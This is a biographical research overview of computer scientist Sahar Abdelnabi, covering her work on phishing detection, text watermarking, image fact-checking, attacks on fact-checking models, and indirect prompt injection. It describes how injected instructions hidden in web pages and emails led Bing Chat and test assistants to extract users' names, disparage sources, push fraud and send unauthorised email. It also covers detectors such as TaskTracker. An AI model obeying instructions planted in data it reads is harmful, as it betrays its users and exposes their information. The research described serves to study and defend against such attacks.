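# Sahar Abdelnabi: career and research from CISPA to Microsoft and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

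## Education and early research on phishing, text watermarks and misused images

Sahar Abdelnabi is a computer scientist who works on the security and safety of AI systems, especially large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue it, which lets them answer questions and follow instructions. She studied at Ain Shams University in Cairo from 2008 and worked as a quality assurance engineer at Mentor Graphics from 2013 to 2017. She then moved to Saarbrücken, Germany, where she earned a second master's degree (2017 to 2019) and a doctorate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security (2019 to 2024). She joined Microsoft in February 2024, about ten months before defending her dissertation, and has led a research group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen since October 2025.

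### Cairo and Saarbrücken

Abdelnabi's CV lists a bachelor's degree (2013) and a master's degree (2017) in computer and system engineering from Ain Shams University. She did the master's while working at Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA), where she tested the company's software for designing electronic circuits. During this period, in 2016, she worked with Seif Eldawlatly and Mahmoud Khalil on her first listed paper, which is about predicting epileptic seizures from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

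In Germany, she continued to work on brain signals for a while, as a research assistant on brain-computer interfaces under Andreas Bulling at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. She was also studying for a master's in computer science at Saarland University. A 2019 paper she wrote with Bulling and Michael Xuelin Huang is about a keyboard that people operate by looking at the keys. Each key flickers at its own rate, and the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate, so the EEG shows which key a person is looking at.

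Abdelnabi moved into security through Mario Fritz, who supervised her master's at Saarland University and then her doctorate. Fritz's group is at CISPA, a national cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken that belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's network of large public research centres. He describes the group's field as trustworthy AI and AI security and safety, with applications in cybersecurity, health, computer vision and language processing.

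### Phishing pages that nobody has reported yet

A phishing page imitates a website, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. Blocklists catch such a page only after someone has reported it, so researchers have long tried to detect phishing pages by their appearance. A page that looks like the bank's but has a different address is suspicious. This approach can miss pages that aren't exact copies, since an attacker may imitate a part of the site for which the defender has no screenshot, or change the layout slightly.

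Abdelnabi, Katharina Krombholz and Fritz took up this problem in *VisualPhishNet* (2019), which they presented at the security conference CCS in 2020. Abdelnabi (2024), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Machine Learning*, her dissertation, describes the project as an extension of a master's thesis. The system is a "triplet" network, a name that refers to how it learns. Training uses three screenshots at a time: an anchor *a*, a second page *p* from the same website, and a page *n* from a different one. The network turns each into a list of numbers, and training reduces the loss

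$$\max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$$

where *d* is the distance between two such lists and *m* a safety margin. The loss reaches zero only when the two pages from one site lie closer together than the pages from different sites, by at least the margin. After many triplets the network has learned something like a house style for each website, which can cover a page it has never processed. A new page that falls close to the style of a trusted site, without belonging to that site, counts as phishing.

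The team collected 9,363 screenshots from 155 trusted websites and 1,195 phishing pages that imitated them. The system matched 81% of the phishing pages to the right website, and 93.25% of a newer set. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates phishing pages from harmless ones, was 0.9879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are good results for pages that no blocklist would contain, but the system protects only the websites on its list, so a small credit union that nobody has added would get no protection.

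### A four-bit message in a paragraph

The second project addressed machine-written news. By 2020 language models could write articles that readers sometimes rated above human ones, and the available detectors became less accurate when the generating model was larger or chose its words by a different procedure. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020) proposed watermarking the text at the source. Watermarking means hiding a detectable signal in generated text or images so that their origin can be traced later. In the paper's scenario, a company sells access to a language model, marks everything the model writes, and gives news platforms a decoder to check incoming articles. The company can give different customers different marks, so that a fake article can be traced to an account.

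Their system has three parts, all of them transformers (the type of neural network on which LLMs also rest).

The hiding network receives a passage and a four-bit message, such as 1010. Its first half condenses the passage into a vector, a list of numbers. A small layer expands the message into a vector of the same length and adds the two together. The second half receives this sum at every step as it reproduces the passage word by word. Since nobody has a collection of passages with and without watermarks, the network trains by copying its input, while the added message causes it to change a few words.

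The revealing network receives only the finished text and estimates the four bits. Its errors are used to adjust the hiding network during training, but gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a word. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore used a standard workaround (Gumbel-Softmax) that treats the choice as a weighted mixture of words when computing the corrections.

The third part, the discriminator, learns to separate marked from unmarked text, while the hiding network learns to defeat it. The total loss is a weighted sum,

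$$L = w_A L_A + w_{rec} L_{rec} + w_m L_m$$

with one term for fooling the discriminator, one for reproducing the passage and one for recovering the message. The terms pull against each other: a perfect copy carries no message. The message term needed about five times the weight of the others, or training neglected it. A second round of training added penalties for changes of meaning and for ungrammatical sentences.

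The system usually makes a very small edit, such as changing "the opening track from their 1987 album" to "the opening track of their 1987 album". It encodes the bits mostly in prepositions, articles and auxiliary verbs, without a fixed table matching words to bits. These small edits depend heavily on the discriminator. When Abdelnabi trained the system without one, it used rare words as markers and produced sentences such as "He was appointed Bunbury commanding officer."

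On Wikipedia text, cut into passages of 80 words, the revealing network recovered 97.04% of the bits, where guessing would give 50%. Four bits prove nothing by themselves, since one unmarked passage in sixteen would match by luck. So the method strings passages together and asks how likely it is that *k* or more of *n* bits agree by chance:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.5^{n}$$

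An 800-word article holds 40 bits. If 34 of them match, the probability of this happening by chance is about four in a million. Some accuracy can therefore be traded for better prose. For example, the hiding network can write 20 versions of each passage and keep the one that a language model rates most natural. Bit accuracy then drops to about 86%, which is still ample for a long article. With this setting, a classifier trained to spot marked text scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is about chance. Classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.98 against the version without a discriminator.

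Abdelnabi then tested the watermark by attacking it. Randomly deleting words or replacing them with synonyms, at rates between 5% and 20%, lowered bit accuracy by at most 6.5% and damaged the text far more than the watermark. The table shows the results of more elaborate attacks. Its last column shows how much each attack increased the watermarked text's distance in meaning from the original. A negative value means the attack brought the text closer to the original.

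| Attack | Attacker's model | Loss of bit accuracy (points) | Change in distance from original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (a network that "repairs" text) | trained on unmarked text | 1.9 | +31% |
| Adding a second watermark | separately trained copy | 12.6 | +66% |
| Removing the watermark | trained on a separate copy's output | 11.5 | +11% |
| Adding a second watermark | the owner's own model | 46.8 | +23% |
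| Removing the watermark | trained on the same model's output | 41.6 | −55% |

The last two rows show the most serious attacks. An attacker who has the owner's model, or pairs of texts from before and after marking, can remove almost all of the watermark. Someone who knows the whole design but has to train a copy is much less successful, because two copies trained from different starting points hide their bits in different places. The watermark therefore depends on keeping the model secret, and each extra party that holds part of the model adds some risk.

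In the user study, six judges rated sentences from 0 to 5 for naturalness and correctness. Watermarked sentences averaged 4.5 and unmarked ones 4.65. Sentences watermarked with an older technique, which swaps words for synonyms from a fixed list, averaged 3.42. The first two scores are close, but the panel was small, and the system made some grammatical errors, such as "who has were in office since 2009".

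Two limits are more serious. The tests used only human-written Wikipedia text, although the watermark was intended for machine-written text. The scheme also depends on capable models staying behind a company's interface. Abdelnabi and Fritz argued that training one's own model was too expensive for most attackers, citing an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3. They did not have to account for strong models that anyone can download and run without the watermark.

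A companion project applied a similar idea to images. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2020) hid a 100-bit fingerprint in every training image and found that image generators trained on these images reproduced it in their output. A decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly for every combination of generator and dataset except one, where it read 93%.

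### Was this the first call to watermark generative AI?

On her personal page, Abdelnabi states that this work was the first, in 2020, "to propose and call for watermarking generative AI for language and vision". Taken literally, the claim is too broad. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) had already proposed a general way to mark the outputs of machine-learning algorithms so that they could be recognised later, and applied it to machine translation, which also generates text. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite the paper for the statistical test above, but not in their survey of earlier watermarks.

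That survey, which the dissertation repeats, covers work going back to the 1990s. Early methods changed a document's spacing or fonts, and copying and pasting destroyed the mark. Later ones replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences by rule. In 2017 Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki used a neural network to write text, with hidden bits determining which part of the vocabulary each word came from. Most of this work served other purposes, such as protecting authorship or sending secret messages, so it does not settle who first wanted to mark the output of generative models, though it weakens any claim to have been first. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite earlier work even for the suggestion that a model's owner should watermark its output. That work, a preprint by Zhang and colleagues, appeared in August 2020, a month before their own preprint and a month after the fingerprinting paper.

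The claim in the paper is narrower and much easier to defend. Abdelnabi and Fritz describe their system as the first to learn end to end how to hide data in text, with no hand-written rules. Two years before ChatGPT, they also considered the institutions such a scheme would need, including a trusted third party to hand out watermarks to competing companies. In her dissertation, Abdelnabi credits Fritz with the idea of watermarking generated text. The two developed the architecture and verification together, and Abdelnabi designed the extra training penalties, comparisons, metrics and attacks.

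Later work on watermarking LLM text mostly pursued the same goal with a different method. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a watermark that needs no second network to rewrite the text. Before each word, the preceding text determines a pseudo-random split of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and the software makes green words slightly more probable. A detector that has the rule counts the green words and runs a significance test. This is closer to the 2017 system than to the transformer of 2020. Abdelnabi and Fritz had rejected splitting the vocabulary because it constrained the language model too much, but favoring green words slightly, instead of banning half the vocabulary, removed much of that objection. Google DeepMind later built a watermark of this general family, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models, and reported in 2024 on a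 trial with nearly 20 million responses. Paraphrasing the text with another model still weakens such watermarks.

Since the proposal, the EU has also adopted the AI Act, whose Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Fritz lists an independent expert study on the technical means of doing so among his recent activities.

### Checking a photograph against the web

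Watermarks offer no protection against out-of-context images, which are genuine images paired with false or unrelated captions. Making one takes no skill, and a search for traces of manipulation finds nothing because the image is unaltered. Abdelnabi, Rakibul Hasan and Fritz built a checker for such pairs and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. According to the dissertation, Abdelnabi developed the idea with Fritz, collected the evidence and built the system, while Hasan and Fritz advised on the user studies and the writing.

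The checker automates what a careful reader does with a search engine. It runs a reverse image search on the picture, which returns up to 20 results, and a crawler collects the captions and titles that accompany the picture elsewhere, along with names and topics that Google associates with it. It also runs an ordinary image search on the caption, which returns up to ten pictures. The system then compares the captions it found with the given caption, and the pictures it found with the given picture. In one example, the given caption places the British politician David Cameron at a campaign visit in Essex, while the captions found on the web place him in Kingston, Jamaica.

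Much of what a search returns is irrelevant, so the system has to weigh it. It does this with memory networks, which store each piece of evidence *j* in two learned encodings, $a_j$ for matching and $c_j$ for content. Given an encoding *q* of the picture or caption under test, the network computes

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot a_j), \qquad o = \sum_j p_j c_j + q$$

The weights $p_j$ (the "attention") add up to one and are larger for evidence that resembles the query, so the output *o* consists mostly of the relevant items plus the query. The system has separate memories for captions, names, scenes and objects in pictures. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, assesses how well the picture and its caption match, and a small classifier combines these results into a probability that the pair is false.

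For training and testing the team used NewsCLIPpings, a dataset in which Luo and colleagues had automatically matched real news photographs with the captions of other real news stories. The results on its 7,264 test pairs:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone, without web evidence | 66.1% |
| Web evidence, simply averaged | 70.6% |
| Full checker | 84.7% |

So evidence alone helps a little, and weighing it helps a lot more. Both kinds were necessary. An early version with 73.5% accuracy fell to 62.5% without the found pictures and to 57.4% without the found captions. (The largest single gain, nearly 11 points, came from a technical step that puts the outputs of the components on a common scale.)

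Because the true pairs come from published articles, a search may return the original article, and the system could learn to label a pair true or false by whether the search found it. To test for this shortcut, Abdelnabi removed exact matches from the same website for the true pairs and retrained the system. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and later improvements brought it back to 84.7%. Some of the original performance probably relied on the shortcut, but most of it did not.

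In the first of two user studies, eight crowd workers did the checker's task, judging 100 pairs with all the collected evidence. They averaged 81.0% accuracy, and the best reached 89%. The checker got 80% on the same pairs. In the earlier study by Luo and colleagues, people without web evidence averaged 65.6% and caught only 35% of the false pairs. The crowd workers found the pictures more helpful than the other evidence, but about one pair in eight remained hard to verify despite the evidence.

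The second study tested whether the attention weights help human fact-checkers. Two groups of eight workers judged the same 100 pairs. One group saw the four highest-weighted items of each type and averaged 86.2%, while the other saw the four lowest-weighted and averaged 77.7%, so the higher-weighted evidence was evidently more useful. This does not show that four good items are better than the full set used in the first study, because the second study used different pairs, chosen for having plenty of evidence.

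Abdelnabi presents the checker as an aid to people, and its likely rate of false alarms supports this. About half of the test pairs are false, a much higher share than in an ordinary news feed. If only one caption in a hundred were false, then among 10,000 pairs the checker would catch about 85 of the 100 false ones but also flag about 1,500 of the 9,900 true ones, so roughly 19 in 20 alarms would be wrong. The checker may still be worth having as a filter that shows fact-checkers where to look first, with the evidence attached, but it would be far too unreliable to give verdicts automatically.

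The system's other weakness is that it depends on what the search engine returns, so someone who plants enough false captions on the web could change the result. Abdelnabi and her co-authors found no such case in their dataset and left the question open, but she made it the subject of her next project.

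## From attacks on fact-checkers to indirect prompt injection

A fact-checking model retrieves evidence for a claim and labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided. Researchers had mostly tested such models on unaltered evidence. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) assumed that someone had tampered with the evidence. They had in mind real cases from Wikipedia, where people had deleted political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied", and where an organised campaign had slanted the Croatian edition for almost a decade.

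According to the contribution statement in her dissertation, Abdelnabi came up with the idea of attacking the evidence. Fritz suggested turning it into a taxonomy of attacks and pointed her to real incidents. She worked out the taxonomy, built the attacks and ran the experiments.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

The attacker aims either to hide the evidence that would settle a claim or to plant evidence for a false one. For example, the claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the Korean television show *Weekly Idol* is false. Wikipedia names the hosts as the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. An attacker can hide the names by rewriting the sentence as "The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts", which is still true but no longer helps to check the claim. To plant evidence, an attacker changes the names. One planted sentence in the paper gives the hosts as Yoo Jae Suk and Kim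 Jong Un.

The threat model also specifies the attacker's access and knowledge. Some attackers can replace existing sentences, while others can only add new ones, for instance by creating a page. The attacker never has the defender's verification model, which gives the verdict, and has to train a substitute. In the main tests, the attacker has the defender's retrieval model, which picks the evidence. The attacks worked almost as well when the attacker trained a separate retrieval model or had only a tenth of the training data.

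One way to hide a sentence is to replace some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. A human reader notices nothing, but the model no longer recognises the words. Another is to generate many paraphrases and keep the least relevant one,

$$x_{A} = \arg\min_{x} R_{A}(x, c)$$

where $R_A(x,c)$ is the attacker's estimate of how relevant sentence *x* is to claim *c*. No paraphrase needs to be false.

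Planting by rewriting takes two steps. The attacker first measures how much each word *w* of the evidence sentence *s* contributes to the correct verdict,

$$I_{w} = o_y(s) - o_y(s_{w})$$

where $o_y$ is the probability that the stand-in model assigns to the correct label, and $s_w$ is the sentence with *w* blanked out. The attacker then blanks out the words that matter most, and a second network fills the gaps to suit the claim. Nobody had a collection of false claims with matching false evidence to train this network on, so Abdelnabi trained it on true claims and their real evidence. Given a false claim, it fills the gaps in the same way and produces false evidence.

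The tests used FEVER, a dataset of more than 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia. The main target was KGAT, a fact-checking model that labels each claim using the five sentences it ranks as most relevant. The table shows how often its labels were right.

| Attack | Aim | Supported claims | Refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Look-alike letters | Hide | 39.6% | 50.3% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | Hide | 51.0% | 54.3% |
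| Newly written replacement sentence | Hide | 29.9% | 46.8% |
| Evidence rewritten to fit the claim | Plant | – | 38.4% |
| New evidence written for the claim | Plant | – | 42.0% |

Hiding attacks that changed the verdict mostly changed it to "not enough information". Planting attacks made false claims look supported. The planting results are more worrying because the attacker added only two sentences and left the true evidence in place. Even one added sentence reduced accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 44%.

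Hiding evidence works only if the altered sentence replaces the original. When Abdelnabi added the version with look-alike letters but kept the original, accuracy barely changed (88.3% and 70.6%). A second, independent copy of the evidence is therefore a good defence against hiding, but a much weaker one against planting.

A further experiment suggests why one false sentence can outweigh a true one. Abdelnabi wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims and generated evidence for the counterclaims, to test whether KGAT would start rejecting the true claims. It seldom did. In one case, three planted sentences named Columbia Pictures as the studio that released the film *Soul Food*, and one true sentence named Fox 2000 Pictures. KGAT still labelled the true claim supported, with a probability of 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that this apparent robustness has the same cause as the failures. The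 model may respond to any sentence that agrees with the claim and give little weight to those that disagree. Planted evidence would then seldom make it reject a true claim but could very easily make it accept a false one. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it directly, but it makes sense, since FEVER gave the models no practice with evidence that contradicts itself.

The planted *Soul Food* sentences also suggest a defence. They date the release to 2012, 2009 and 2004, so a checker that went on to verify the details of its evidence would find that the sentences contradict each other.

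Wikipedia was the only source in these tests, whereas human fact-checkers normally consult several. Abdelnabi and Fritz made no edits to the live site, so they could not measure how many of the altered sentences Wikipedia's editors would have caught. They also did not test whether the planted sentences deceive people.

### Instructions inside the data

The preprint appeared in September 2022, when fact-checking models were still mostly a research topic. By February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat was answering the public's questions using web pages it had just retrieved, so attackers who tampered with those pages could target a product in public use. They also no longer needed to plant false evidence, because they could put instructions to the model in the page.

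Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in data an LLM will read, so that the LLM follows them instead of its user's. The preprint *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the term. Abdelnabi shared first authorship with Kai Greshake, of Saarland University and the security company sequire technology.

In her *Research Statement*, written while she was at Microsoft, Abdelnabi gives an example with no attacker. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. One message contains a request to send a confirmation as soon as possible. The assistant, which can send email, sends the confirmation, although the user never authorised a reply.

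The model can make this mistake because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved emails all arrive as text in the same context window, the text that an LLM processes at one time. The form of a sentence does not show whether the model should follow it or only summarise it. A programming language's grammar helps software separate commands from data, but a request in ordinary English can take almost any form.

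A filter for harmful text doesn't solve this, because the sentence in the email is polite and the assistant should act on it if it comes from the user. Abdelnabi therefore distinguishes indirect prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules. The problem in a jailbreak is what the text asks for, but any instruction from a third party crosses a security boundary, even a harmless one.

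Greshake and colleagues describe four ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can put it on a web page or in a code repository for an LLM to retrieve, send it directly, for example by email, or trick users into pasting it into a chatbot. The fourth way is to hide the injection, for example by encoding the instructions, putting them in an image, or planting a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

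They adapted their categories of harm from conventional computer security because they reasoned that particular tricks would change faster than attackers' goals. They tested each category on Bing Chat, on GitHub Copilot (which suggests code) or on their own test applications, which had mock versions of tools such as email and search.

| Harm | What the injected instructions caused | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
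| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed out the user's name and put it in a link | Bing Chat, test application |
| Fraud | It announced a fake gift card and asked the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | It recommended harmful links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | An email assistant forwarded the injection to the user's contacts | Test application |
| Intrusion | The LLM fetched new orders from a mock attacker's server, or reloaded old ones from its memory | Test application |
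| Intrusion | Comments in a code package influenced code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gave false or slanted summaries, or suppressed a source | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | It timed out, or searched with corrupted queries | Bing Chat |

### The tests on Bing Chat

Abdelnabi designed the Bing Chat attacks. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, could read whatever page was open. The team wrote web pages on their own computers and hid instructions for the chatbot in HTML comments, which the browser does not display. This let them test a real product without putting the attacks on the public web.

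The attacks took little skill, which the team emphasized by leaving spelling mistakes in the instructions. *Fact-Saboteurs* had needed stand-in models and training data, but these instructions were in plain English and often worked on the first attempt. At that time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed the same kind of text when it came from a page. In most cases, the injection also kept affecting the rest of the conversation.

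The instructions could also be vague. In one test, they were to get the user's name and to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but they didn't specify how. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with a personal code derived from the name. An attacker running that site could have read the code.

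In another test, the team used hidden text to instruct Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times*. When asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat replied that the *Times* had lost its credibility and searched for evidence to support this claim. One article it cited was about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge, which has nothing to do with the quality of its reporting. The team also got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The chatbot cited an article that it summarised correctly when there was no injection. These cases most resemble Abdelnabi's earlier work, except that here the evidence was genuine and the chatbot misreported it.

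These examples show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed, because the paper reports no success rates. The authors explain that a rate is hard to define for open-ended conversations, in which the outcome also depends on what the user says. Some of the persuasion was clumsy, and nobody tested it on unsuspecting users. The Copilot attack worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. The team also didn't try an injection that Bing had to find through its own search, although they cite people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. A few working examples on a real product are still strong evidence for a security warning, since an attacker can try again with almost no effort. The team reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI.

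### Who found it

Abdelnabi's dissertation lists who contributed what to this paper. Greshake, with Shailesh Mishra and Christoph Endres, proposed attacking LLMs by placing prompts in external data. Abdelnabi later refined the idea as "indirect prompt injection". Greshake built the first exploits and the test applications and drafted the sections on them. Fritz proposed a taxonomy, as he had for *Fact-Saboteurs*. Abdelnabi finalized the taxonomy, created the threat model, designed the Bing Chat attacks, wrote the final paper and led it through peer review. Greshake, Fritz and Thorsten Holz helped with the writing.

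Shorter accounts leave out that the original idea came from three of Abdelnabi's co-authors. On her personal page, she writes that "our work" was the first to "identify, coin, and taxonomize" the vulnerability, crediting the group. Her research statement credits "my work" with uncovering and coining it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where she now leads a group, lists "pioneering work on indirect prompt injection" among her contributions. The name, the final taxonomy and the attacks on a real product are a large enough share of the work to explain her equal first authorship.

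Whether the group was first depends on what they are supposed to have found. Prompt injection was already a public topic in September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, following instructions contained in text it had been given to translate. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022) discussed the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, using the name that stuck. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes text that it should only store or look up, and explained that many exploits depend on getting data treated as instructions. By the 16th, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable solution for prompt injection.

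So the confusion of data with instructions was known five months before the preprint. In Goodside's examples, however, the person who wrote the hostile text was also the one using the model. A case that Willison (2022) linked to that week is closer to the later attack, because outsiders were steering somebody else's program. Twitter users had derailed a GPT-3 bot belonging to Remoteli.io. Greshake and colleagues added the case where the attacker never touches the application and the victim is an ordinary user of it, along with a systematic account of what could follow.

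Their paper is inconsistent about whether the vulnerability was new. In the introduction they call indirect prompt injection "a completely uninvestigated attack vector", but in the ethics section they concede that whether it is a wholly undiscovered vulnerability "is a grey area", since it was already well known that prompts can steer LLMs. The second description is better. In her research statement, Abdelnabi claims only to have been first "in the academic community", which is easier to defend, though the paper cites earlier academic work on direct prompt injection. The group has a much stronger claim to the term and the taxonomy than to the discovery of the underlying flaw.

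### Reception

The paper won the best paper award at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, in 2023. That summer the team also presented it at Black Hat USA, a large security industry conference. Their slides, *Compromising LLMs* by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), list all six authors as speakers and list demonstrations on Bing, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Willison (2023), who had followed the subject since its first week, called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. *Vice*, *Wired*, *Die Zeit* and *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Abdelnabi or her co-authors. She reports in her dissertation that the paper inspired several attacks on ChatGPT plugins.

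Abdelnabi's page lists several bodies that have featured the work: the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the US standards institute NIST, and two organisations that catalogue security threats, OWASP and MITRE. The Max Planck institute goes further, describing it as "widely adopted" by NIST, MITRE, OWASP and Microsoft. Both descriptions come from interested parties, and neither specifies what each body used. A body may, for example, have included the term in a list of threats without adopting the paper's taxonomy.

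### The dissertation and the idea of context

Abdelnabi combined these projects in a dissertation at Saarland University, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Machine Learning to Online and Societal Safety*. The first part, "Information Context and Veracity", covers the text watermark, the checker for out-of-context images and *Fact-Saboteurs*. The second, "From Static Models to Dynamic Applications", covers indirect prompt injection and a study in which LLMs negotiate with one another.

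The link between them is "context", which Abdelnabi defines as information about a piece of information, such as who wrote a text or where an event took place. People can change how others understand content by removing or adding context. A watermark adds context to a text by marking it as machine-written, and the image checker tries to recover the context that a false caption has replaced.

In her conclusion, she instead describes lost context as a weakness of the models themselves, since their training does not teach them to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones or to trace where an instruction came from. On this view, a fact-checker that accepts a planted sentence and an assistant that follows instructions in an email fail for a related reason, because both give too little weight to the source of a text. At Microsoft she later encountered attacks of this kind, in which AI assistants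 prioritized untrusted emails from outside a company over its internal documents. She compares this to the planted evidence in *Fact-Saboteurs*.

The comparison is limited because a fact-checker needs to know how credible a source is, whereas an assistant needs to know whether the source is entitled to give it instructions. An assistant with access to a reader's email account should not obey a command in a newspaper article, even if the newspaper is reliable. Better judgement about credibility would therefore help with planted evidence but leave much of the injection problem unsolved. The negotiation study is less closely related to this theme, and the dissertation presents it mainly as a new way to evaluate LLMs over many steps.

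Abdelnabi defended the dissertation on 19 December 2024 and received the grade *summa cum laude*. The examiners were Fritz, Battista Biggio and Florian Tramèr. Biggio and Tramèr are both known for research on attacks against machine learning.

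## Microsoft, 2024 to 2025: detecting and testing prompt injection

In February 2024, a year after the Bing Chat attacks, Abdelnabi joined the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of security flaws in the company's products, including such attacks. She was based at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, UK. According to her CV, she researched AI security and safety and assessed reports to Microsoft's AI bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

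Her team also shared responsibility for Microsoft's guidelines for rating the severity of AI flaws, and gave recommendations on reported incidents. In her research statement, Abdelnabi writes that the job taught her about flaws in complete products and about the defenses their developers need. The exploits in which Copilot favored untrusted emails were one example. She thinks indirect prompt injection may be the most realistic way to attack deployed AI systems, because the systems have so many users and the attacks are so easy. She also co-mentored an internship project in which LLMs wrote queries for CodeQL, a tool that searches program code, to find variants of a known flaw.

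### Measuring the confusion of instructions and data

By 2024 many researchers blamed prompt injection on the failure of LLMs to separate instructions from data, but they had not agreed on how to measure this failure. Egor Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed a way to measure it in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024). Zverev, of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), led the work, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

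They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task *s*, a text *d* and a short extra request *x* (the "probe"), they put the probe first in the data and then in the instructions, and compare the results:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here *D* measures how much the model's two distributions of possible outputs differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero.

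Nobody can compute this exactly for a real LLM because it has too many possible outputs. The team therefore wrote probes with a one-word answer that was unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instructions.

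On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). More capable models did not do better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because weaker models have trouble doing two things at once. The test was somewhat harsh because it put the data in the user's turn, where developers train models to follow requests. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped generate the test.

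Fine-tuning, or further training, brought the seven open models to an average of 95.5%. It also made them less useful. When they were supposed to answer a probe, they did so 50.0% of the time, down from 67.8%. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a different architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) later proposed one and used their test to evaluate it.

### Reading task drift from activations

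In the meantime, a product could at least try to detect when the separation had failed. Abdelnabi worked on this with her Microsoft colleagues Aideen Fay, Giovanni Cherubin, Ahmed Salem and Andrew Paverd, and with Fritz. Their 2024 paper *Get my drift?*, on which Abdelnabi and Fay share first authorship, introduced a detector called TaskTracker. They presented it in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

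The detector looks for task drift, which happens when an LLM departs from the user's task because of instructions in the data it was given. Other detectors try to recognise an attack in the incoming text. The team thought defining what an instruction looks like was too error-prone, so they studied how the text affects the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

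First, the model processes only the user's task, such as "summarise this email", and the detector records the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). Then the model processes the task together with the email, and the detector records the activations again. Finally, it subtracts one from the other:

$$\Delta_l = h_l\big(T(x)\big) - h_l\big(T(x_{\text{pri}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{pri}}$ is the user's task alone, *x* is the task plus the outside text, and $h_l$ stands for the activations in layer *l*. *T* is a template that adds an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, because the detector needs only the activations just before the list would begin. In a preliminary experiment on one model, detection worked about as well without the template. A linear classifier (logistic regression) then turns the difference into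 a probability that the text has introduced a new task.

For training, the team took passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions, and used the questions or general requests such as translation as the user's task. They inserted a second task, either a harmless trivia question or an ordinary request, at the start, middle or end of half the examples. The test set contained kinds of injection that were absent from the training data, including jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks.

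On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, TaskTracker's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect) was at least 0.99 at the best layers, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer, which has processed the text least. The next table compares TaskTracker on one of these models, Phi-3 14B, with two classifiers that read the text. The table's second test set is an internal Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, several languages and subtler injections.

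| Detector | Team's own test set | Microsoft's internal set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.974 | 0.728 |

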